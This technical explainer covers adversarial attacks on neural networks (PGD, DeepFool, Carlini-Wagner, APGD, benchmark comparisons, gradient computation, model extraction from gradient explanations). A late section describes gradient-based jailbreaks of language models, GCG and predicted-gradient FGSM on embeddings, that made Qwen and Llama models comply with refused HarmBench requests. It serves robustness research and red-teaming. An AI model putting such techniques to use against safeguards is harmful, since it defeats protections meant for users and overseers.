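Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded what happens during a PGD run. He trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, once normally and once each with adversarial training at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$. PGD took 20 steps of size $\epsilon/4$, so a pixel could cross its allowed range in eight steps, leaving twelve for corrections. The table gives the accuracy that remained after the best of three random starts.

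| Training | No attack | PGD, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | PGD, $\epsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Most images fooled the normally trained network after the first update, so repeating the step added little. The adversarially trained networks often took many steps to fool, or were not fooled at all during the run. Durgule also measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Early in the attack at $\epsilon = 0.1$, it averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. These are turns of about 41 and 79 degrees, so for the second network the first gradient is a poor guide to the gradient's direction even one small step later.

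Durgule concludes that the course of the loss is a poor guide to robustness, because the two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves (ending at 0.39 and 0.44) although their robust accuracies differed by 60 percentage points. But he recorded the curves at $\epsilon = 0.1$, where the accuracies are only 2 points apart and one would expect similar curves. The 60-point gap is from $\epsilon = 0.2$.

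### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

BIM and PGD need a budget in advance. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, instead looks for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the label. For a linear model with two classes and score $w \cdot x + b$, the boundary is a flat surface, and the shortest way to it is at right angles:

$$r = -\frac{w \cdot x + b}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

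The 784-pixel model has a logit of 2 and weights of 0.05 or −0.05. Its weight norm is therefore $\|w\|_2 = 0.05 \times 28 = 1.4$, and the smallest L2 change is $2/1.4$, or about 1.43. Because the weights all have the same magnitude, this change moves each pixel by $1.43/28 = 0.051$, so it is also the smallest L-infinity change found earlier.

DeepFool needs only one step on a linear model because its linear approximation is the model itself. The step ends exactly on the boundary, where the two classes tie, so in practice the attacker has to go slightly further. A deep network's boundary is curved, so the attacker approximates it with a flat one, steps to that, and repeats from the new point until the label changes.

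With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own boundary. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) writes out the rule for this case. If $\ell_0$ is the original class, the attacker estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class $\ell$ as

$$\frac{|f_\ell(x_k) - f_{\ell_0}(x_k)|}{\|\nabla f_\ell(x_k) - \nabla f_{\ell_0}(x_k)\|_2}$$

and steps towards the nearest. That need not be the class with the second-highest score. A rival that trails by 2.0 but gains 4.0 per unit of distance is 0.5 away, while one that trails by only 1.0 but gains 1.0 per unit is 1.0 away. Comparing all the classes takes the full Jacobian, which Sheatsley and colleagues point out is expensive when there are many.

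The method also extends to other measures of perturbation size. For L-infinity, the update becomes a signed gradient step just long enough to reach the estimated boundary, so the attacker doesn't have to choose $\epsilon$.

DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation that changes a neural network's classification, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes. It stops at the first point it finds across the decision boundary, although another such point may be closer to the original image. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for a closer point by moving the image back towards the original each time it crosses the boundary and continuing the search.

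### Carlini and Wagner: distance plus margin

Carlini and Wagner went back to the approach of Szegedy and colleagues, who minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the target class's loss. They kept the sum but replaced the loss:

$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+r), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ is the amount by which the target's logit falls short of the highest other logit. Once the target's logit is at least as high, $f$ is 0 and only the distance term matters, so the optimiser starts to shrink the perturbation. A positive $\kappa$ requires the target's logit to exceed the others by at least $\kappa$, which gives a more confident wrong answer.

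Cross-entropy works less well because its gradient varies too much. Carlini and Wagner found an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of more than 500,000. A constant $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore too large by the end, when the distance has almost no effect on the optimiser's steps. The margin between logits changes much more evenly.

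Carlini and Wagner tested seven objectives on MNIST and call cross-entropy the worst, but their results don't fully support this. When target classes were chosen at random, attacks using cross-entropy always succeeded, though their perturbations were 25% larger than those from attacks using the margin between logits. Attacks using the same margin computed from probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time.

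To keep pixels valid, they optimise an unrestricted variable $w$ and set each pixel to $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1. They chose this over clipping because clipping after each update can disrupt optimisers whose updates depend on earlier steps, such as Adam, which they used.

The search for $c$ makes the attack slow. Carlini and Wagner found that on MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with values below 0.1 and always succeeded with values above 1, but the higher values gave larger perturbations. To find the best value for each image, they tried 20 values with 10,000 steps each. Pixel values must then be rounded to whole grey levels, which can undo such small perturbations, so Carlini and Wagner sometimes had to adjust individual pixels afterwards.

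The attack found smaller L2 perturbations than DeepFool. Against the easiest target, its perturbations averaged 1.36 on MNIST, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool, and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.85. In the untargeted test on ImageNet, the averages were 0.32 for the attack and 0.91 for DeepFool.

The penalty needed a further adjustment for L-infinity, which measures only the largest change to the input. Reducing that change lets another become the largest, so the optimiser alternates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by 10% after each success. With random targets, this reduced $\epsilon$ modestly compared with repeated signed steps, from 0.19 to 0.16 on MNIST and from 0.014 to 0.013 on CIFAR-10. For the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, repeated signed steps did better (0.0078 against 0.0092), although Carlini and Wagner claim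 that their attack always finds smaller perturbations.

### Momentum and adaptive step sizes

A signed step has the same length however close the image is to a peak of the loss. If the best value for a pixel is 0.03 away and the step is 0.1, the pixel's value jumps past it, then back, and never settles. One remedy is momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next. Durgule reports that Dong and colleagues showed in 2018 that momentum can steady the direction of repeated steps and make the attack more effective.

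Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD), from 2020, combines momentum with a step size that changes during the attack. Sheatsley and colleagues give its update as

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,s_k + (1-\eta)(x_k - x_{k-1}), \qquad \eta = 0.75,$$

where $s_k$ is the ordinary gradient step. If a pixel last moved up by 0.1 and the new step would move it down by 0.1, it moves down by only 0.05. If the two agree, it moves the full 0.1. The attack also adjusts the step size according to how well the search is progressing, so the user doesn't have to choose one.

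APGD can use cross-entropy or the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

$$-\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}},$$

where $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, with the first class correct, it is $-1.0/1.9 = -0.53$. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it unchanged, whereas cross-entropy would become almost flat. A variant, APGD$_t$, aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. Both versions of the loss appear in AutoAttack, a set of attacks that researchers use to test defences.

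### Interchangeable parts

These methods have enough in common that Sheatsley and colleagues could split them into parts and recombine those parts, which the table lists. Here, a saliency map is any rule that turns the Jacobian into a direction, as in the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA).

| Attack | Loss | Saliency map | Norm | Random start | Step rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Cross-entropy | None | L-infinity | No | Plain gradient |
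| PGD | Cross-entropy | None | L-infinity | Yes | Plain gradient |
| JSMA | None | JSMA's | L0 | No | Plain gradient |
| DeepFool | None | Nearest boundary | L2 | No | Plain gradient |
| Carlini and Wagner | Logit margin plus distance | None | L2 | No | Adam, with the tanh variable |
| APGD | Cross-entropy or DLR | None | L-infinity | Yes | Momentum, adaptive size |
| FAB | None | Nearest boundary | L2 | No | Gradient plus backward step |

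Sheatsley and colleagues tested 576 attacks, covering every combination of four losses, three choices of saliency map, three norms, four step rules, an optional random start and an optional tanh variable. Eight were known attacks, counting the two versions of APGD separately, and the other 568 were new. Across seven datasets, which included images, network traffic and malware, no attack was best at every perturbation size.

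Many of the new combinations beat the known attacks. On MNIST, the best L-infinity combination needed an $\epsilon$ of 0.22 to push accuracy below 1%, compared with 0.24 for APGD with DLR, 0.28 for BIM and 0.29 for PGD. The ranking depends on the criterion, however. DeepFool and FAB ranked near the bottom of the L2 attacks because they never pushed accuracy below 1%, although they removed most of it with very small perturbations.

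Comparisons of attack components partly supported common practice. Random starts helped in 51 of the 83 statistically significant comparisons, though they were a poor choice for L0 attacks because they change many pixels. The tanh variable made attacks worse in all 86 such comparisons. Adam came out ahead more often than any other step rule.

The results also depended on the network under attack. The ten best L2 attacks on an ordinary MNIST network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. An attack that does well on undefended networks may therefore be a poor test of a defence.

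### Which attack is strongest?

The inventors of a new attack usually test it themselves, choosing the networks, the settings and the number of steps. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under one set of rules. The study tested them on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, most of them with defences, and counted any wrong class as a success.

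Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image, equivalent to 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Counting steps alone would favour attacks that make several passes per step. For methods such as PGD that need a fixed $\epsilon$, the same limit covered the search for the smallest $\epsilon$ that worked.

The benchmark scores each attack against the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found for each image. If $A$ is the area under the curve of remaining accuracy against $\epsilon$, the score on one network is

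$$\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}},$$

where $\rho$ is the accuracy without an attack and $\epsilon_0$ is the size at which the combined best results reach zero accuracy. For a network with perfect clean accuracy, the area is simply the average perturbation size, with sizes above $\epsilon_0$ counted as $\epsilon_0$. If $\epsilon_0$ is 10, the best possible average is 4 and an attack averages 5, it scores 5/6, or 83%. The final score is the mean over the networks. The table gives the winners, including those for L1 size, the sum of the absolute changes.

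| Size measure | CIFAR-10 | Score | ImageNet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | σ-zero | 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | APGD | 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN, level with APGD | 92.9% | DDN | at least 98.1% |
| L-infinity | APGD$_t$ | 97.6% | APGD$_t$ | 99.2% |

DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm) and PDPGD (Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent) both search for the smallest perturbation. In the L-infinity results on CIFAR-10, FGSM scored 62.9%, BIM 94.6% and APGD$_t$ 97.6%, so most of the improvement came from repeating the step rather than from later refinements.

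Speed can still be a reason to choose a weaker method. For L2 on CIFAR-10, one DeepFool implementation used about 510 passes and 21 seconds, while DDN used nearly 2,000 passes and 278 seconds, but DeepFool scored only 40.6%. The Carlini and Wagner attack is not in the top five for L2, but the limit of 2,000 passes put it at a disadvantage. Cinà and colleagues had to fit its search for $c$ into that limit, whereas the original experiments used 200,000 steps.

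Results sometimes varied more between implementations of the same attack than between different attacks. APGD for L1 on CIFAR-10 scored 90.9% in the original code and 26% in the ART library, which by default used five random starts instead of one and so ran out of passes. On ImageNet with an L-infinity limit, the original APGD code scored 39.1% using cross-entropy loss, while the AdvLib version scored 97% using DLR loss. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. An APGD result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the library, the loss and the number of starts.

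Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient, so that its length doesn't determine the step, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. Few use Adam or momentum, which seems to conflict with the findings of Sheatsley and colleagues. But Sheatsley and colleagues varied one part of the attack at a time, while the benchmark compared complete attacks that differ in several ways, so the benchmark is weaker evidence about any single part.

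### A 2026 challenger

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) revisits the problem that a high loss doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. In one example, PGD lowered the correct class's probability to 30% but failed because that was still the highest of any class. Another attack on the same image left the correct class at 35% but succeeded by raising a wrong class to 57%.

Sequential Difference Maximization aims to maximise the gap in probability between the most likely wrong class and the correct one. It works in stages, each starting from the result of the last. The first stage lowers the correct class's probability. Later stages use a ratio designed to reduce the probabilities of lower-ranked classes, so that more of the probability goes to the most likely wrong class. The attacker then repeats the cycle.

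Liu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34 and a WideResNet-28-10 protected by four kinds of adversarial training. Each attack used $\epsilon = 8/255$ and 500 steps in total. The table gives success rates for the ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. "Margin attack" is their version of Carlini and Wagner's method with a fixed $\epsilon$, and the average covers all four defences.

| Attack | Standard adversarial training | Average |
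|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| Margin attack | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| APGD | 57.3% | 50.1% |
| SDM | 58.8% | 54.3% |

On average, the margin attack achieved more than half of SDM's gain over PGD, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the choice of objective. Under L2 at the main budget of 1.0, however, the margin attack did worse than PGD against every defence, while SDM still did best.

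The experiments also show that PGD cannot fully stand in for all first-order attacks. On the standard adversarially trained ResNet-34, the margin attack succeeded where PGD failed on 1.6% of all images in the dataset, and PGD succeeded where the margin attack failed on another 1.8%. Differences this small can matter when published defences are a percentage point or two apart.

In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, SDM led at $\epsilon = 4/255$, 8/255 and 12/255, but APGD was slightly ahead from 16/255 upwards (92.9% against 92.6% at 16/255). This contradicts their claim that SDM was the strongest at every perturbation size. Their main comparisons also leave out APGD$_t$, which won the L-infinity category in AttackBench, and Liu and colleagues describe SDM as comparable to AutoAttack rather than better. SDM is a serious candidate for tests at the usual $\epsilon$ of 8/255, but these results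 are not enough to put it above APGD$_t$. Durgule's study tested only PGD, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

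## Why does the gradient require the architecture and the parameters?

Every attack described so far computes a derivative of the network at the current input, and most recompute it after each change to that input. By the chain rule, this derivative is a product, and nearly all of its factors depend on the model's architecture and parameters.

### The chain rule, layer by layer

In a network with $L$ layers, layer $k$ multiplies the output of the layer before it by a weight matrix $W_k$, adds a vector of biases $b_k$ and applies an activation function $\phi$, such as ReLU:

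$$u_k = W_k h_{k-1} + b_k, \qquad h_k = \phi(u_k), \qquad h_0 = x.$$

The last layer has no activation function, so $u_L$ is the vector of logits, $Z$. The input gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla_x J = W_1^\top D_1 \, W_2^\top D_2 \cdots W_{L-1}^\top D_{L-1} \, W_L^\top \, \nabla_Z J.$$

Each $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix of the activation slopes $\phi'(u_k)$, one for each unit in layer $k$. The rightmost factor, $\nabla_Z J$, gives the effect of each logit on the loss. For cross-entropy, it is the vector of class probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's probability. If the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 and the first class is correct, it is $(-0.34, 0.24, 0.10)$.

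Every weight matrix appears in the product, and the biases affect the gradient indirectly by shifting each $u_k$, which changes the slopes and the logits. The architecture sets the number and order of the factors, the shape of $\phi$, and which entries of each matrix are zero or share a value, as they do in a convolutional layer. The slopes also depend on the input, so the attacker has to run the network on $x$ before computing the gradient.

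### An example with two inputs

A network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and no biases is small enough to work by hand. The hidden units have weights $(1, -2)$ and $(3, 1)$, and the output weights are 2 and 1, so the score is

$$f(x) = 2\max(0,\, x_1 - 2x_2) + \max(0,\, 3x_1 + x_2).$$

A ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative inputs. Each active unit adds its input weights, multiplied by its output weight, to the gradient, and inactive units add nothing.

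| | At (1, 1) | At (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the first unit | −1 (inactive) | 1 (active) |
| Input to the second unit | 4 (active) | 10 (active) |
| Score | 4 | 12 |
| Input gradient | (3, 1) | 2(1, −2) + (3, 1) = (5, −3) |
| FGSM step to lower the score | (−ε, −ε) | (−ε, +ε) |

The derivative with respect to the second input changes sign between the two points because the first unit switches on. At (3, 1) with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the correct step lowers the score from 12 to 11.2, while the step that was correct at (1, 1) lowers it only to 11.8.

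Small changes to the network can change the gradient, just as moving the input does. If the first hidden unit had a bias of 2, it would be active at (1, 1) and the gradient there would be (5, −3). If its output weight were 0.4 instead of 2, the gradient at (3, 1) would be (3.4, 0.2), and the attacker would have to darken the second input instead of brightening it. If the hidden units were linear instead of ReLUs, the gradient would be (5, −3) everywhere. An attacker who is wrong about one bias, one weight or the activation function can therefore get the sign of a pixel's derivative wrong.

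The attacker does not need the exact parameters the developers stored, though, because any parameters that give the same function also give the same gradient. For example, hidden weights of $(2, -4)$ with an output weight of 1 compute the same function as hidden weights of $(1, -2)$ with an output weight of 2.

### One backward pass gives every derivative

Backpropagation is reverse-mode automatic differentiation applied to neural networks. The software runs the function forwards and records the intermediate values, then applies the chain rule from the output back to the inputs. At (3, 1), the forward pass records 1 and 10 as the inputs to the hidden units. The backward pass starts with a derivative of 1 at the output and multiplies it by the output weights to get (2, 1). Both hidden units are active, so their slopes leave these values unchanged. Multiplying by the hidden weights and adding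 gives $2(1, -2) + 1(3, 1) = (5, -3)$, so one backward pass produces both input derivatives.

Computing the gradient for an image with 268,203 inputs also takes one backward pass. In *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) report that a reverse-mode gradient takes less than 6 times as many operations as the original function, and typically 2 to 3 times as many. The multiple does not grow with the number of inputs. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this the cheap gradient principle and credits Phil Wolfe with observing it in 1982.

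The alternatives to reverse mode get slower as inputs are added. Forward-mode differentiation follows the effect of one input at a time through the network, so a full gradient takes one pass per input. Finite differences change each input slightly and rerun the function, which for the image above means 268,204 runs. Baydin and colleagues timed all three on a formula from thermodynamics. With 50 variables, the gradient took 2.0 times as long as the formula itself in reverse mode, 7.7 times in forward mode and 28.6 times with finite differences. With 8 variables, the figures were 2.2, 2.7 and 6.9, in the same order.

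Reverse mode saves time but uses more memory. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) explains that the software has to keep a record of the forward pass because the backward pass uses those results. In the worst case, this storage grows in proportion to the number of operations, although a program can save memory by recomputing some values. An outsider doesn't have this record. A user who sees only the score of 12 can't tell which hidden units were active, and can't run the backward pass without the model. Such an attacker can still estimate derivatives from outputs, but this takes many more queries.

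### What the attacker has to know

Papernot and colleagues list five levels of attacker knowledge, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What the attacker has | Exact input gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and network architecture | The network with its weights and biases, the training data, the training algorithm and the loss | Yes |
| Network architecture | The layers, activation functions, weights and biases | Yes |
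| Training data | A substitute dataset from the same distribution, but not the architecture | No |
| Oracle | The ability to submit chosen inputs and see the outputs | No |
| Samples | Pairs of inputs and outputs that the attacker could not choose | No |

The names are misleading because Papernot and colleagues define "architecture" to include the values of the weights and biases. Their paper describes the Jacobian attack as working "solely by using knowledge of the DNN architecture", which a reader could easily take to mean that knowing the type of network is enough. In the usual sense, an architecture is only the design: the layers, their sizes and connections, and the activation functions. Two networks of the same design can compute quite different functions, as changing one output weight from 2 to 0.4 showed. The list has no level for an attacker who knows the design but not the weights,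 which is one of the cases the NIST taxonomy calls grey-box.

The top two levels are equivalent for computing a gradient because, as Papernot and colleagues note, an attacker who has the parameters doesn't need the training data. The attacker doesn't need the training algorithm or its settings either.

Papernot and colleagues do count the training loss as extra knowledge. They place the earlier attacks, including FGSM, at the top level because those attacks differentiate the network's cost function, while their own differentiates the outputs directly. But an attacker can use any loss. Sheatsley and colleagues write the gradient of every loss-based attack as

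$$\nabla_x J = \left(\frac{\partial Z}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_Z J.$$

The model determines the Jacobian $\partial Z/\partial x$, but the attacker chooses the loss $J$ that gives $\nabla_Z J$. This loss can be cross-entropy, the margin between two logits or a single logit, regardless of which loss the developers used in training.

With a single score, as in the two-input network, the choice of loss does not affect FGSM. Any loss that rises as the score falls has a gradient that is a negative multiple of the score's gradient, so all such losses give the same signs. With three or more classes, the choice can matter. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the logits of three classes at rates of 1, 1.2 and 0, with the first class correct and the probabilities from the earlier example. Cross-entropy then changes at a rate of $-0.34 + 0.24 \times 1.2$, or about $-0.05$, so an attacker using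 it would darken the pixel. But brightening the pixel shrinks the gap between the first two logits at a rate of 0.2, so an attacker using the margin would brighten it. An attacker can choose either loss without knowing how the developers trained the network.

### When a service returns gradients

An attacker could also get the gradient from the company that runs the model. The company might explain the model's decisions by showing which pixels mattered most, and the simplest such explanation is the input gradient. With the gradient of the relevant class score, an attacker could run FGSM after one query, or a multi-step attack with one query per step, without seeing the model's weights.

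Such a service would quickly reveal the model's weights through its gradients, as Milli, Schmidt and colleagues showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018). For a linear score $w \cdot x$, the gradient is $w$, so one query is enough. In the two-input network, subtracting the gradient at (1, 1) from the one at (3, 1) gives $(5, -3) - (3, 1) = (2, -4)$. This equals the first hidden unit's weights multiplied by its output weight, because only that unit switches on between the two points.

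Their algorithm does the same for a network with one layer of $h$ ReLU units and no biases:

1. Choose a random line through the input space.
2. Query the gradient at points on the line, halving the interval each time, to find two very close points with different gradients. A hidden unit has switched on or off between them.
3. Subtract one gradient from the other. The result is the unit's weights multiplied by its output weight, possibly with the wrong sign.
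4. Continue along the line until every hidden unit has turned up.
5. Query the score at $2h$ points and solve a set of linear equations to find the correct signs.

If the hidden units' weight vectors are linearly independent, this recovers an equivalent network with high probability after a number of queries proportional to $h \log h$. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs. An attacker who sees only scores can use the same algorithm by estimating each gradient from the scores, but this multiplies the number of queries by roughly the number of inputs.

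The proof covers only two-layer networks, so Milli and colleagues tried a simpler method on larger ones, training a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. For a convolutional MNIST network, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries when it learned from outputs alone. The equivalent figures for a convolutional CIFAR-10 network were 100 and 10,000. For two deeper CIFAR-10 networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, reaching 75% accuracy took about a tenth as many queries with gradients. A large saving is unsurprising because each gradient contains a number for every input value. Smoothing the gradients by averaging them over noisy versions of the image gave the original model almost no protection against copying.

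The copier needed neither the original architecture nor real images. Gradients usually helped even when the copy had a different architecture, although they helped very little when a ResNet-18 copied a VGG11. When the queries were random noise instead of digits, the copy of the MNIST network reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while a copy trained on outputs reached 71% after 10,000. These tests measured how accurately the copies classified images, not how well an attack computed on a copy would work on the original. However, a copy trained to match the gradients is a natural place to compute such an attack.

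### The path from input to output

Even with every parameter, an attacker cannot use the chain rule to compute the gradient if some function between the input and the output is not differentiable. Papernot and colleagues assume that each unit has a differentiable activation function, and point out that this excludes very few networks because training with backpropagation already requires it. A ReLU has no derivative at 0, but its input is rarely exactly 0.

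They also exclude networks whose connections form loops. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because Baydin and colleagues explain that automatic differentiation can handle programs with loops and branches. It follows the operations that the program carried out for the given input, so the derivative describes only the branch that ran. If the program contains a rule such as "if the brightness is above 0.5, use the second model", the derivative contains no information about what would happen if the input crossed that threshold.

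A rounding function is flat except where it jumps, so its slope is 0 almost everywhere. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive steps, so one rounding step can make the whole gradient zero even when the system is still sensitive to its input. Suppose a system rounds its inputs to whole numbers before passing them to the two-input network. At (3.2, 1.1), the network receives (3, 1) and returns 12, and both derivatives are 0. Yet lowering the first input to 2.4 changes the rounded input to (2, 1) and the score to 7.

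The sign function in FGSM has the same problem, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes when discussing adversarial training. The perturbation depends on the weights only through a sign, whose derivative is zero or undefined, so gradient descent on the weights can't take into account how the attacker would respond to a change in them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried differentiable perturbations instead, such as adding a multiple of the gradient, but these regularised the network less well.

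A deployed classifier often preprocesses an image by resizing, cropping or compressing it before the network receives it. If the attacker knows the preprocessing step and it is differentiable, they can treat it as an extra layer. For example, if the step shrinks a picture by averaging blocks of four pixels, each original pixel receives a quarter of the derivative of the pixel that replaces its block. An attacker who doesn't know about the step can compute a gradient only for the network's input, not for the file they can change. A wrong guess about cropping would assign the derivatives to the wrong pixels. Compression usually includes rounding, whose derivative is zero or undefined, so the chain rule gives no useful gradient through it. Some defences insert steps like these on purpose, with mixed results.

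A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The score is differentiable with respect to the embeddings, but the tokens are discrete. A small step along the gradient usually ends at a point that is not the embedding of any token, so the attacker can't enter it as text.

The Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. If the current token has embedding $E_a$ and a candidate has embedding $E_v$, the linear estimate of the change in the loss is $(E_v - E_a) \cdot \nabla J$. With a gradient of (0.5, −1), moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1) should change the loss by −1.5, and moving to (2, 1) should change it by −0.5, so the first candidate ranks higher. This estimate is unreliable because tokens are too far apart. The attacker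 therefore makes a shortlist for each position, runs the model on a sample of the replacements and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss.

Malware detectors usually turn a file into features, such as counts of keywords or a list of the system functions it uses. The network is differentiable with respect to those features, but the file is converted to features by a counting procedure that has no useful gradient. The attacker also has to turn the altered features back into a file that still runs, and many combinations of features match no working program. This is why Biggio and colleagues only added keywords to their PDF files. Papernot and colleagues suggest that attacks which change few features should suit malware better, since executables are harder to alter than images.

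### Predicting the gradient instead of computing it

Even a cheap backward pass adds up when a developer wants to test a large language model with thousands of adversarial examples. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, replace it with a linear formula. They run the input through the model as far as a middle layer, read the hidden activations $h$ there and predict the input gradient as

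$$\hat g = A h + b.$$

The attacker then takes an ordinary FGSM step along the sign of $\hat g$.

Fitting $A$ and $b$ requires exact gradients. Ciosek and colleagues run complete forward and backward passes on a set of training prompts. For each token, they record the activations at the chosen layer and the gradient of a target logit with respect to the token's embedding, scaled to length 1 to keep only its direction. They also take several FGSM steps from each prompt and record the activations and gradients along the way, so that the training data includes inputs already under attack. They then fit $A$ and $b$ by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients.

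They give a theoretical justification for the linear formula in an idealised model of very wide networks, where the best possible predictor is a linear function of the activations. Even there, the best predictor isn't necessarily exact, and the theory doesn't cover real language models.

In tests on the open model Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted gradient had the correct sign for 59% to 65% of the entries, compared with 50% for guessing. If the mistakes are unrelated to the size of the derivatives, a step with 60% of its signs right achieves only a fifth of the first-order gain of exact FGSM, because the 40% that are wrong cancel the gain from an equal number of correct ones.

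The main experiment used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that a model should refuse. An attack succeeded if perturbing the embeddings made the model comply with a request it had refused before. The table compares FGSM with exact and predicted gradients on three models released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Exact: success rate | Exact: successes per second | Predicted: success rate | Predicted: successes per second |
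|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 0.65 | 6.8% | 4.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | about 1.5 | 11.6% | 8.49 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 1.37 | 15.4% | 7.28 |

On Qwen3-4B, prediction produced 532% more successful attacks per second, although each attempt was only about half as likely to succeed. Attempts per second rose from 5.1 to 60.5, a 12-fold increase. By Baydin and colleagues' estimate, skipping the backward pass should make attempts only 2 or 3 times faster, so much of the remaining speedup presumably comes from stopping the forward pass at the middle layer.

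The speed figures exclude the time needed to fit the predictor. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B, fitting took between 159 and 260 seconds, so the method saved time only after about 1,300 to 2,100 attacks. The predictor is also specific to one model, layer, objective and type of prompt, and it may need to be fitted again after a model update.

Predicted gradients work less well when the attack takes several steps. With ten steps of projected gradient descent on Qwen3-4B, exact gradients succeeded on 35.6% of the requests and predicted ones on 3.9%. Ciosek and colleagues suggest that the errors build up from step to step. On a second benchmark, JailbreakBench, even FGSM did badly with predicted gradients. It never succeeded on Qwen3-4B or Llama-2-7B, and it succeeded on 4% of requests on Qwen2.5-3B. With exact gradients it succeeded on 6% of requests on each of the first two models and 22%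 on the third, though these figures are all rough because there were only 50 requests per model.

Predicted gradients did better in the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack, where the shortlist chosen with them only has to include some good replacements. Against Qwen2.5-3B on HarmBench, the attack succeeded 50.9% of the time with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact ones. Predicted gradients also gave about twice as many successes per second.

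A less accurate gradient can sometimes produce a more successful attack. In a test of single L2 steps on Qwen2.5-3B, exact gradients succeeded on 6.1% of the HarmBench requests, while a predictor that got 59% of the gradient's signs right succeeded on 20.7%. The attack raises one target logit, but success depends on the model's whole answer, so the exact gradient may be optimising a poor proxy for success.

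The method needs less computation than FGSM but at least as much access to the model. The attacker must differentiate the real model to fit the predictor, then read the model's hidden activations for every new input, and an interface that returns only text or class scores allows neither step.

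## What can an attacker do without white-box access?

Computing the exact gradient requires white-box access to the model, but an attack can work with an approximate gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the sign of each derivative, and it can still succeed when many of the signs are wrong.

### How many signs have to be right?

On the 784-pixel linear model, a full FGSM step at $\epsilon = 0.1$ lowers the logit by 3.92. If only a share $p$ of the signs is right, the other pixels push the logit back up, so

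$$\text{fall in the logit} = 3.92\,p - 3.92\,(1-p) = 3.92\,(2p-1).$$

The logit starts at 2, so the label changes once $2p - 1$ exceeds 0.51. The attacker therefore needs to get about 76% of the signs right, or 593 of the 784. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, 63% is enough.

An attacker needs less accuracy on larger images. With 150,528 inputs, and weights that shrink as the number of inputs grows, the full step lowers the logit by 54. If the logit still starts at 2, the attacker needs to get only 51.9% of the signs right. Guessing still fails, as random noise did, but a method slightly better than guessing can succeed.

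The formula assumes that all the derivatives have the same magnitude. In a real network, a wrong sign weakens the attack more at a pixel with a large derivative than at one with a small derivative, and the signs change as the attacker perturbs the image. The attacker can estimate the signs by differentiating a different model or by observing how the target's outputs respond to chosen inputs.

### Borrowing another model's gradient

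A surrogate is a model the attacker owns and uses in place of the target to compute gradients. *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2024) describes surrogate-based attacks as directly using the surrogate's gradient to approximate the target's.

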